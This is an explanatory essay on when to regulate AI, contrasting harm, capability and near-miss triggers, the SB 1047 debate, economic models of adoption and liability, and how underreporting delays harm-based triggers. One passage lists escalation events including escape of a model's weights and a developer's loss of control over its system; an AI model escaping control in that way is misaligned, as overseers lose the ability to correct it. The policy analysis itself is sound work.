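# Waiting for observed harm before regulating AI when the harm is hard to detect

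## What it means to regulate after observed harm

Governments can regulate a new technology before it hurts anyone or after it has. In most countries, a company must show a regulator evidence that a drug is safe before selling it. Most other products go on sale first, and governments add rules if enough people are harmed. Governments have used both approaches for artificial intelligence (AI), and legislators, companies and researchers disagree about which should be the norm.

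A common view is that governments should wait to regulate AI until it has demonstrably hurt people. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticises statements of this view. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, expressed it when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of older computer systems. No speaker says, in the passages the paper quotes, how much harm would be enough.

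A rule based on this view would be a harm trigger, under which regulation begins or tightens when observed harm reaches a stated level. Pure examples are hard to find, but Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, comes fairly close. The Act puts extra duties on a list of high-risk uses, and Article 7 lets the European Commission add to that list. When the Commission judges how risky a use is, it must weigh eleven criteria, including how much harm the system has already caused, as shown for example by reports to national authorities. Recorded harm therefore strengthens the case for stricter rules, but the Commission can act without it, and no particular amount obliges the Commission to act.

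More often, nobody writes the trigger down. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers justified the ban by the "widespread use" of such systems since they had adopted the original Act. They had set no threshold in advance, and acted once they judged that what was happening was bad enough.

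### Other triggers, bans and lawsuits

A capability trigger imposes requirements based on what an AI system can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Holden Karnofsky described the usual form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), where a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place. His example is a model that could coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer tests each model for this "tripwire" ability. If a model has it, the developer may release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release nor keep the model.

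The evidence for a capability trigger comes from laboratory tests, so it doesn't depend on anyone being harmed or complaining. But Karnofsky points out that a model may fail a test and then show the ability when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools. He therefore suggests acting while the tests still show the model some way short of the trigger.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a near-miss trigger calls for action after such an event. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes one for emergencies that cross borders. The first step in its framework is to determine whether AI was a cause of the incident. Certain events then call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to stop them. These include AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear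 weapons, the escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Near-miss triggers take effect earlier than harm triggers, but they still depend on something happening and somebody noticing it.

A harm trigger determines when a rule is adopted, and that rule can be a ban, though people sometimes talk as if the two were opposites. The EU banned some AI practices when it first passed the Act, and banned the sexual-image systems two years later, after they had spread. A person can consistently oppose any ban today and favour a total one once the number of victims reaches some threshold.

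Liability is the last related approach. Under tort law, the branch of law that lets injured people sue, a court orders whoever wrongfully caused an injury to pay for it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, class liability as both a response to harm and a way of preventing it, because the threat of damages makes companies careful. A single injured person can sue without anyone having to count injuries nationally or set a threshold. But that person has to know about the injury, trace it to a defendant, and find the case worth a lawyer's fee. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that relying heavily on lawsuits may undercompensate people who cannot afford lawyers and groups whose losses are large in total but individually too small to sue over. A government that waits for observed harm therefore cannot assume that the courts are dealing with the harms missing from its statistics.

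### Substantive and process rules

"Waiting" can also mean delaying some kinds of rules and not others. Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They give the example of food, where a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. For voice-cloning software, a substantive rule might forbid cloning a person's voice without consent. A process rule might require the company to record who cloned which voice and report any fraud it learns about, without restricting the product itself.

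Casper and colleagues argue that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, because a badly aimed limit has real downsides. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The paper's fifteen recommended measures include registration of advanced models, regular reports on how people use them after release, and duties to report incidents. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that this is a lot of paperwork by saying that the burden is far lighter than that of substantive rules, and that the biggest developers have already publicly promised to carry out some of the most burdensome measures. They also respond to the objection that information collected now will lead to restrictions later. If it does, they argue, the information will have persuaded somebody, which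 is how evidence-based policy should work.

The line between the two is less clear than the food example suggests. A duty to test a model is a process rule unless the law also bars the sale of models that fail. Karnofsky's commitment includes both a test and a possible halt afterward.

People who agree on delaying limits on AI can still disagree about delaying process rules, such as incident reporting. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build up their own capacity. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), by a chartered engineer who blogs under that name, firmly opposes rules for speculative harms. It also calls for an observatory with access to company data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that can order changes to a system quickly. Both essays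 support delaying limits but not monitoring. Someone who would delay process rules as well has to rely on evidence of harm turning up on its own.

### The chain from harm to action

A harm trigger leads to regulation only if several steps happen in order: harm occurs, someone notices it, someone reports it to a body that keeps count, someone identifies the cause, the body counts the case under that cause, the count passes the threshold, and an authority with the power to regulate acts. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) uses "chain of harm" to mean the series of events leading from the use of an AI system to an injury, whereas the steps listed here begin with the injury.

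In an invented but ordinary case, a 79-year-old woman answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson crying. The caller says he has crashed a car, is in custody, and needs $9,000 for bail before five o'clock. She wires the money. The voice came from software that a criminal had fed with clips from the grandson's social media. The trade news site SecureWorld calls these "distress scams" and reports that the FBI has seen them spread from grandparents to a wider range of relatives and friends.

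**Harm occurs.** The victim has lost $9,000, so the case begins. If a bank clerk had stopped the transfer, there would have been no loss to activate a harm trigger, even though the same criminals would have gone on to the next number on their list.

Regulating after observed harm depends on someone noticing the harm, which is fairly likely in fraud. A woman tricked by a caller posing as her grandson may ring him that evening and find that he is at home. But the caller may have begged her not to tell his parents, and she may keep the secret for weeks. If her memory is failing, she may never work out what happened.

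**Someone reports it.** A scam victim could tell her daughter, her bank, the local police, or nobody at all, because she feels foolish and expects no money back. The best-known US tally of such cases comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). If she tells only her bank, IC3 doesn't hear about it. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that reach the body doing the counting. It is low for fraud. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, believes victims never report most fraud, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

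**Someone identifies the cause.** Suppose she does file a complaint. She writes that a man pretended to be her grandson, but she doesn't mention the software because she doesn't know about it. Nobody recorded the call. Criminals ran this scam before voice cloning existed, using a sobbing stranger and a bad line, so even a good investigator may be unable to tell whether the voice was cloned. Hoffmann's test for AI harm requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the injury. Here the link exists, but nobody can demonstrate it. The attribution rate is the share of reported events that the record correctly ties to the technology, and in this case it depends on what a shaken 79-year-old guesses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relays the FBI's warning that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Someone who has read about cloned voices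 may also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a talented mimic.

The body that receives reports of a harm can count them separately only if someone has already thought of a category for them. Before the edition covering 2025, the FBI's annual report gave no separate total for losses from AI-related fraud, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. If a victim had recognized a cloned voice in 2023 and reported it correctly, the loss would have appeared only in the general total. Choosing the right category in advance is hard. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes how authorities in the early days of steam trains worried about passengers running out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding pressure vessels.

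**The count passes the threshold.** For 2025 the FBI linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in total losses. Distress scams accounted for a little over $5 million of the AI-linked losses. If a legislature had set its threshold at $100 million a year, losses from distress scams would fall far below it, but losses from AI-related fraud against older people would be well above it. AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, puts those losses at $352 million in the same FBI data. The woman's $9,000 belongs in both figures. The definition of the harm can therefore decide whether the threshold is met, and an official looking at the $5 million figure cannot tell whether the harm is small or undercounted.

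**An authority acts.** The FBI investigates crimes but does not write rules for companies that sell voice-cloning software, so someone has to take the number to a legislature or agency that can, and that body has to see the matter as its job. The EU's system has the same gap, because national authorities receive the complaints but the Commission has the power to extend the high-risk list.

Real harms most often go uncounted because of underreporting, misattribution, or diffuseness. Underreporting is a failure at the reporting link, where the victim knows of the harm but the counting body never hears of it. Misattribution is a failure at the cause link, where the counting body has the case but files it under another cause. Diffuseness is a failure at the start of the chain, where the harm to each person may be too small to notice. If a faulty billing program had taken $3 from each of 3,000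 customers, the total loss would equal the grandmother's, but probably no customer would notice. Some diffuse harms involve no event at all. Hoffmann's examples include how AI companions affect human relationships and how overreliance on AI affects education, which rarely show up as incidents that anyone could log.

Each of the three links needs a different fix. A simpler complaint form would raise the reporting rate but would not help a victim who cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one. Better forensic tools would help with the voice but not with the $3 overcharge. The losses also compound, because a case counts only if it gets through all three links. If half the cases drop out at each link, one in eight is left.

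By contrast, when a driverless car hits a cyclist and breaks her leg, she and the people on the pavement notice at once. An ambulance comes, then the police. The cause link, the weakest link in the phone scam, is close to automatic. The car has no driver and usually has its operator's name on the door, so people know an automated system was involved even before anyone asks whether it was at fault. The operator has the camera footage and driving logs. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so the case reaches an agency that can demand a recall.

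Most of this comes from the police reports, number plates, insurers and hospital records that developed around ordinary crashes over a century, rather than from anything special about the AI in the car. The operator also knows how many miles its cars have driven. Mileage is a measure of exposure, meaning how much people use a technology, and a regulator can use it to turn a number of injuries into a rate and compare that rate with human drivers'. Nobody keeps a comparable total of cloned-voice phone calls, and only the callers know how many they have made.

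## The case for waiting, and what it assumes

People who want governments to wait for observed harm usually rely on four claims. The first is that early rules are based on guesses about what AI will do. The second is that early rules protect dominant companies and keep the public from benefiting from products that would otherwise be built. The third is that using a technology shows which feared harms are real. The fourth is that when a harm appears, the law can deal with it before it spreads too far.

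The claims about guesses and costs are reasons not to regulate now, whether or not anybody notices harm. The claims about learning and response give us reason to expect that waiting will turn out well, but they fail if harm goes unnoticed.

### Guesses and lost benefits

In an October 2026 essay, prof serious argues for waiting without hostility to regulation, and works comfortably under engineering codes, some backed by criminal penalties. The essay objects that rules for speculative harms can restrict the experiments that would show whether the harms are real, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify the rules. Such rules can also become built into the technology. If engineers design around a rule for ten years, repealing the rule may be much easier than redesigning everything they built to satisfy it.

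The essay also warns that a legislature may feel falsely reassured after passing an ambitious law and stop looking for dull, immediate problems. It adds that the people who would gain from a new technology don't lobby, because most of them don't yet know they would benefit, while established industries are organised and visible.

Some evidence supports the worry about lost benefits. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability law would be extended to them. The finding concerns lawsuits rather than regulators, but the fear of either could deter a company.

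The losses caused by regulation are as hard to count as those from cloned-voice scams, because nobody files a complaint about an implant that a company decided not to develop. So poor detection is not by itself an argument for early limits, since it hides the harm done by regulating as well as the harm done by waiting.

### The fight over SB 1047

The duties in California's SB 1047 were meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and some of the best-known objections to them came from Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She pointed out that the bill would require firms to follow guidance that industry and the federal standards agency had not yet produced. Developers also had no standardised tests to confirm that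 a system could cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for disasters such as a mass-casualty weapon. She wanted the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

A week later, eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent by the technology trade association NetChoice and allied groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and urged the state to punish people who misuse AI instead.

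On 19 August, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo warned the speaker of the state assembly that the bill could cement the dominance of the large AI companies (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Supporters had said that only a few major firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo argued that a handful of regulated firms can influence the regulator and protect their own position. They also thought the bill would fail at its main purpose. They wanted federal controls on physical materials and equipment instead, because a weapon maker needs those, and they argued that a model nobody could publish in California would still reach Californians over the internet.

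Lofgren contrasted the bill's "hypothetical" risks with "demonstrable" ones, among which she listed misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and lost jobs. Much of her argument depends on that distinction, which is less solid than it looks. A rejected job applicant can't see that a screening program turns down women more often than men, because finding that out requires comparing thousands of applications. Which harms count as demonstrable therefore depends partly on which ones researchers have looked for.

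Lofgren and Eshoo backed the bill's whistleblower protections and called its new public reporting requirements a positive change. In her earlier letter, Lofgren also cited a federal report that advised the government to actively monitor models with openly published weights but not to restrict them. She wanted to delay the limits and start collecting information, much as Casper and colleagues recommend, although they were criticising arguments like hers.

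Newsom's position supports waiting less than the usual quotation suggests. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before taking action. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He added that small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which supports regulating when systems reach certain capabilities rather than when harm is observed.

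*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI safety rules, separates two arguments that people conflated in the SB 1047 debate. The first is that nobody has seen the predicted catastrophes, so nobody has statistics on them. The group answers that people can sometimes foresee a disaster without statistics, as geologists did with the eruption of Mount St. Helens after more than a century of quiet. The comparison is a little generous, because that volcano had erupted before. The second argument is that nobody knows what the safety rules should say. The group answers that governments can still ask developers what they spend on security or which serious incidents they have had. This answer is better, and it matches what Casper and colleagues say about process rules.

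### Learning by use

Gans developed a mathematical version of the claim that use reveals harm, in response to calls for a pause on AI. In his model, a single planner decides how widely society uses AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability µ the technology is harmful, and then each unit also does damage d. Because d is larger than b, a planner who knew the technology was harmful would stop using it.

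The planner starts out not knowing. If AI is harmful, the chance of a warning by the end of the first period equals the share of society using it, x. With no use there can be no warning, and at full use a warning is certain. If no warning comes, the planner lowers the probability of harm to

µ(1 − x) / (µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ)

Gans describes this as an assumption that "no news is good news".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. A planner who could learn nothing would use AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent. Now suppose the planner puts that probability at 30 percent. Full use in the first period has an expected result of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 70 percent chance of an all-clear, worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the whole plan is worth 0.43.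 The planner should adopt AI everywhere at once, despite the expected loss in the first period.

Writing δ for the weight on the second period, full adoption is the right choice whenever µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), which is about 39 percent here. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff he derives gives a plus.)

These results depend on being able to stop using AI. Gans also considers the case where early users can't go back. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 30 percent should now avoid AI altogether. At 27 percent, the planner should start by adopting it in a bit under half of the economy. At 20 percent, the best first step is about two-thirds of the economy, compared with all of it if the planner could reverse course. Irreversibility makes an optimist more careful, but a mild pessimist may still find a limited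 trial worthwhile.

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", where tests uncover harm at a fixed rate however many people use the product, so there is no reason to speed up adoption to learn more. He thinks pre-market testing suits drugs and building codes better than it suits AI that interacts with human behaviour. A trial might show that a chatbot makes homework easier to fake, but not how schools and students will respond over the following years.

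For hard-to-detect harm, the assumption that matters most is that full use of a harmful technology is certain to reveal the harm. Gans himself calls this assumption key. If full use instead revealed the harm only one time in ten, a first period without a warning would lower the planner's probability of harm from 30 percent to about 28, which is still too high to continue. The planner would lose 0.2 on the trial and learn almost nothing, so a planner who understood this would never begin. With these numbers, adopting AI in order to learn is worthwhile only if the chance of noticing harm is at least 47 percent.

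A planner who wrongly believes that detection is perfect does even worse, because they take a period without observed harm as proof of safety and carry on. They expect the plan to be worth 0.43, but its true expected value is about −0.30.

The optimist's case holds up better. At a 20 percent probability of harm, using AI is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of detecting the harm, because the expected benefits exceed the expected damage from the start. But the plan loses a little over half its value, since the planner usually won't find out when to stop. Gans also excludes one harm from his analysis, the concentration of economic and political power, because he finds it unclear that any kind of learning could guide policy on it.

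### Damage that society cannot undo

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how long society should delay the technology, whereas Newsom's correspondents wanted to delay the rules. Their model economy has many sectors, each using an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Their examples include mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back to the old one. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable.

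In their numerical example, they set the chance of an eventual disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, the expected wait is 20 years, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. By their formula, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40.

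A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it gains today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster strikes soon, the chance that the sector is stuck with the new technology when it does, and the cost of being stuck. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the rest follow at an increasing pace. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years and the last after a little over 40.

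Their oddest result is that a faster-growing technology can justify a slower rollout. With growth of 3.8 percent, the first sectors adopt it sooner, at about year nine, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices little. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small compared with output.

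Private companies would move faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt AI in the wrong sectors first, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt AI and high-damage sectors wait until a set date. Regulators would need to know roughly how much damage AI could do in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable to expect, and cite the EU's list of high-risk uses as an example.

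They disagree with Gans about where evidence comes from. In their model, time reveals the risk, and wider use does not speed this up. They defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they concede in their conclusion that early use might help with learning. Gans says this difference is why his advice differs from theirs.

Both analyses, however, assume that the planner learns of harm quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner sees a disaster as soon as it happens. If people noticed only half of all disasters, 20 years without an observed disaster would lower the probability that the technology is harmful from 20 percent to about 15, instead of to 8. If they noticed one in ten, the probability would still be about 19 percent, and part of that would be the chance that a disaster was already under way. A planner who followed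 the original timetable would then allow the technology into the more dangerous sectors on very little evidence. Poor detection strengthens the advice to move slowly where mistakes are hard to undo, but it invalidates the schedule for speeding up.

Slow detection also affects whether adoption can be reversed. A company can change a hosted chatbot overnight, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Most uses of AI probably fall between these two cases, and they become harder to reverse with time. A school that finds a problem in the first year can go back to its old textbooks, but after ten years it may have no teachers who remember the old course. Acemoglu and Lensman use a similar example, arguing that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. So a harm that stays hidden for long enough can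 turn Gans's favourable case into his unfavourable one. Rules can also become harder to reverse, if prof serious is right that engineers build early regulation into their designs.

### Leaving it to the courts

Some people who would delay regulation expect lawsuits to take its place. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when that makes sense. His paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares lawsuits with regulation for an activity that might cause an accident. Each party spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h. The socially optimal x for each party minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

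Under liability, a party instead minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues after harm occurs and y is what the party can afford to pay. If victims always sue and the party can always pay, the two expressions are identical and liability works perfectly. If either condition fails, the party takes too little care. A company that could cause $10 million of harm but faces a lawsuit only one time in ten plans as though the harm were $1 million.

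Regulation's weakness in the model is that the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each party is and has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. This is another form of the worry about early guesses. Shavell finds that the best policy is often to combine regulation with liability, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need and liability leading the riskier parties to take more care than the standard requires. But if q is low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. His examples of low-q harms are health and environmental risks, where the harm is hard to trace to its source or spread across many people.

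A year later, in the abstract of *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell listed four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the full harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Cost favors liability, because courts spend money only when harm occurs, whereas regulators generally have to spend it more often.

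*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains the standard remedy for injurers who escape liability, which is for courts to raise damages to 1/q times the harm, where q is the probability that the injurer is sued. The company in the example would owe $100 million on the one occasion when somebody sued, so its expected payment would again equal the harm. But the company may not have $100 million. A court would also need to know q, which is low in these cases precisely because most victims never come forward. If no victim ever sues, q is zero and raising damages has no effect.

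Shavell's general rule is that liability has an advantage when victims naturally observe how they were hurt, because it makes use of what they know. Regulation may do better when the state has to make an effort to find out. The cyclist with the broken leg fits the first case well. The grandmother in the phone scam could hardly sue the maker of software she never knew was involved.

### Responding in time

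The last claim in the case for waiting is that the law can catch up. Newsom's veto message offers some support for it. He had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days, so a legislature can act quickly once it recognises a problem. After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were both moving on AI governance (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

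The important word in Newsom's phrase is "known". The AI policy publication Transformer describes a hypothetical case in which a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold and legislation then takes another 24 months, which may be too late. It proposes requiring companies to plan their responses and test their models now, but leaving the details of the thresholds out of the law until people understand them better. If lawmakers waited for observed harm, the 24 months would start only after the capability had hurt people and somebody had noticed.

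prof serious deals with this better than most advocates of waiting, because the essay does not ask governments to wait passively. Evidence from tests and near misses should allow action before people suffer harm, and evidence from real use should allow action before a problem becomes widespread. That makes the proposal more demanding than a harm trigger, because everything rests on the observatory and on the expertise of its staff. The essay doesn't say what governments should do about new AI systems in the years before such a body is working, or which law would oblige companies to hand over the data. A government that put off the rules and never paid for the observatory would be following only half of the advice.

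## How missing reports delay a trigger

A harm trigger responds to recorded harm, which lags behind actual harm. If harm grows at a steady rate and the same share of it is always recorded, simple arithmetic gives the delay. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative.

Suppose the true harm from one use of AI doubles every T years, and call the moment when it crosses the threshold, K, year zero. After t years, true harm is running at K · 2^(t/T) a year. Let r be the reporting rate and a the attribution rate, and suppose that reports reach the total L years late. The harm on record in year t is therefore

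r · a · K · 2^((t − L)/T)

The trigger fires when this figure reaches K. K then stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves 2^((t − L)/T) = 1/(r·a), and so

t = L + T · log2(1/(r·a))

The log2 term is the number of times true harm must double after reaching the threshold before recorded harm reaches it too. If one-eighth of the true harm is recorded, that number is log2(8), or 3.

Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at $100 million of harm a year, and harm doubles every year. Victims report one-tenth of the harm, the body that counts it attributes a quarter of the reported harm to AI, and reports arrive six months late. The record then includes only one-fortieth of the true harm, so the true harm must reach 40 times the threshold before the recorded harm reaches it. That takes about 5.3 years, and the reporting delay adds six months, so the trigger fires about 5.8 years late. By then,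 AI is causing about $5.7 billion of harm a year, and victims have lost about $8 billion since the true harm crossed the threshold.

Poor reporting accounts for 3.3 of those years, poor attribution for 2, and the lag for the remaining half year. The lag adds disproportionately to the loss because it comes when the yearly harm is largest. Without the lag, the accumulated loss would be about $5.6 billion.

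Doubling the reporting rate saves one doubling time, whatever the starting rate. Going from 10 to 20 percent saves a year in this example, while going from 90 to 100 percent saves about eight weeks. *Modelling the Impact of Reporting Rates on Outbreak Detection* (Abell, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of foot-and-mouth disease on 40 Australian dairy farms. As farmers became more likely to report sick animals, the authorities detected the outbreak sooner, but each improvement saved less time than the last. Earlier detection also meant smaller outbreaks. The reporting rate had little effect on which control strategy worked best, so in this model missing reports mostly delayed the response. Abell and colleagues did not simulate a reporting rate of zero, because nobody would ever have detected the outbreak.

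### Growth, lag and harm that levels off

The delay also depends on how fast harm grows. The illustrative cases here vary only the growth rate, keeping the $100 million threshold, the six-month lag and the assumption that one-fortieth of the harm is recorded.

| How true harm grows | Delay | True harm when the trigger fires | Loss since crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 months | 1.8 years | $16 billion a year | $5.7 billion |
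| Doubles every year | 5.8 years | $5.7 billion a year | $8 billion |
| Doubles every 5 years | 27 years | $4.3 billion a year | $30 billion |
| Rises by $100 million each year | 39.5 years | $4.1 billion a year | $82 billion |

When many cases go unreported, people live with a slow-growing harm for decades before the trigger requires anyone to act. They lose more in total than they would from a fast-growing harm, even though slow growth leaves more time to respond. Slow growth may also be more realistic. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase* (2015) examined 20 outbreaks of infectious disease and found that most grew more slowly than steady doubling would predict.

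When harm grows quickly, a lag in detecting it matters more. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* that cases in Europe doubled about every three days at the start of the pandemic, and that about nine days passed between infection and detection. Nine days is three doublings, so newly confirmed cases reflected the epidemic when it was about one-eighth of its current size, even before allowing for cases that were never found.

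Some reports also arrive later than others. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance* points out that when an alarm depends on the count for a given week or month, late reports can keep that count below the threshold until most of them arrive. The alarm then sounds late or not at all. An agency that checked each year's total only once would never count the reports that arrived afterward.

Governments can gain time by watching a place where the problem appears earlier. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, modelled an epidemic spreading from one region to another. Border measures that waited for detected local cases almost always came too late, because infected travellers had already arrived unnoticed. Measures based on surveillance in the region of origin left more time. A government could do the same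 with an AI harm that spread abroad first, provided somebody there was recording it. Missing reports can also make a single outbreak look like several. Arino and colleagues treat a gap of more than 14 days between detected cases as the end of an outbreak, so one unbroken chain of infection can look like several small, separate outbreaks when some cases go undetected.

Some harms may level off before recorded harm reaches the threshold, because criminals run out of easy targets or people become more careful. In the illustrative example, recorded harm reaches the $100 million threshold only if true harm reaches $4 billion a year. If true harm levels off at $3 billion, recorded harm settles at $75 million and the trigger never fires, even though victims keep losing 30 times the amount at which the legislature meant to act.

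A harm that stays just under a threshold can end up worse than one that crosses it. *Adaptive Network Modeling of Social Distancing Interventions* (2021) describes simulated epidemics in which distancing began only once infections reached a set level. A wave that peaked just below that level triggered no distancing, lasted longer and infected more people than a wave that reached it.

An undercount has the same effect as a higher threshold. *A general framework for optimising cost-effectiveness of pandemic response* (2022) modelled the 2021 Covid outbreak in New South Wales and varied the number of cases needed to trigger distancing measures from 50 to 450. The ninefold increase raised peak infections and deaths by roughly four to seven times. The effect weakened above 300 cases at the levels of compliance estimated for the state, so further delay may matter less once a response is already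 late.

### Known and unknown undercounts

A large undercount need not delay a trigger if the government knows its size. If a legislature knew that one-fortieth of the harm was recorded, it could set the threshold for recorded harm at $2.5 million, which would correspond to $100 million of true harm. It could also lower the threshold to about $1.8 million to allow for the six-month lag, and the trigger would fire on time.

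A steady undercount also leaves the growth rate unchanged, because one-fortieth of a doubling quantity doubles just as fast. *The Novel Coronavirus, 2019-nCoV, is Highly Contagious* (2020) shows this in real data, using infected travellers to estimate how fast the outbreak was growing and when it began. When the assumed chance of detecting a case fell from 50 to 10 percent, the estimated growth rate stayed at 0.29 a day, but the estimated start moved back six days, from 18 to 12 December 2019. The delay formula gives a similar shift of about five and a half days, because five times as many cases is about 2.3 doublings at that growth rate.

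An undercount of unknown size is a harder problem. Suppose, again for illustration, that the record may hold anywhere from one-fortieth to one-fifth of the true harm. Those shares differ by a factor of eight, or three doublings, so if harm doubles every year, the possible dates for the trigger to fire span three years. When recorded harm reaches $100 million, true harm six months earlier could have been anywhere from $500 million to $4 billion a year.

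Lowering the threshold changes which error is more likely but cannot remove this uncertainty. If the legislature assumes a middle value, about one-fourteenth, the trigger may fire up to a year and a half too early or too late, before counting the lag. If it assumes one-fortieth and the truth is one-fifth, the trigger fires when harm is only an eighth of the intended level.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a harm spans more than a hundredfold. If the harm doubled every year, a hundredfold range would leave the date the trigger fires uncertain by 6.6 years.

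Stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods using the same method, which suggests basing a trigger on growth. A legislature might require action if recorded harm doubled three years in a row. That trigger would work however large the undercount was, as long as the reporting rate stayed constant, but it would also fire for very small harms that were growing quickly.

Recorded harm is true harm multiplied by the share that gets reported, so it can change when only reporting changes. Suppose that true harm is flat at $2 billion a year and that news coverage doubles the share on record from one-fortieth to one-twentieth. Recorded harm rises from $50 million to $100 million and the trigger fires, although the only change is that more people have come forward. In this example the government should have acted years earlier, so it does the right thing for the wrong reason. A falling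 share is worse because it delays the trigger while harm grows. If the share starts at one-fortieth and falls by a fifth each year while true harm doubles each year, recorded harm grows by only 60 percent a year. The trigger then fires after about 8.3 years, with true harm at about $33 billion a year.

Pellis and colleagues think drift in reporting is more likely to hide growth than to create a false appearance of it, because a burst of extra testing soon ends. That is reasonable over days or weeks, but reporting can keep improving for much longer. Recorded autism in Denmark rose by 400 percent between 1995 and 2010, and *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* cites an analysis of the national registries that attributed about 60 percent of the increase to changes in reporting practices.

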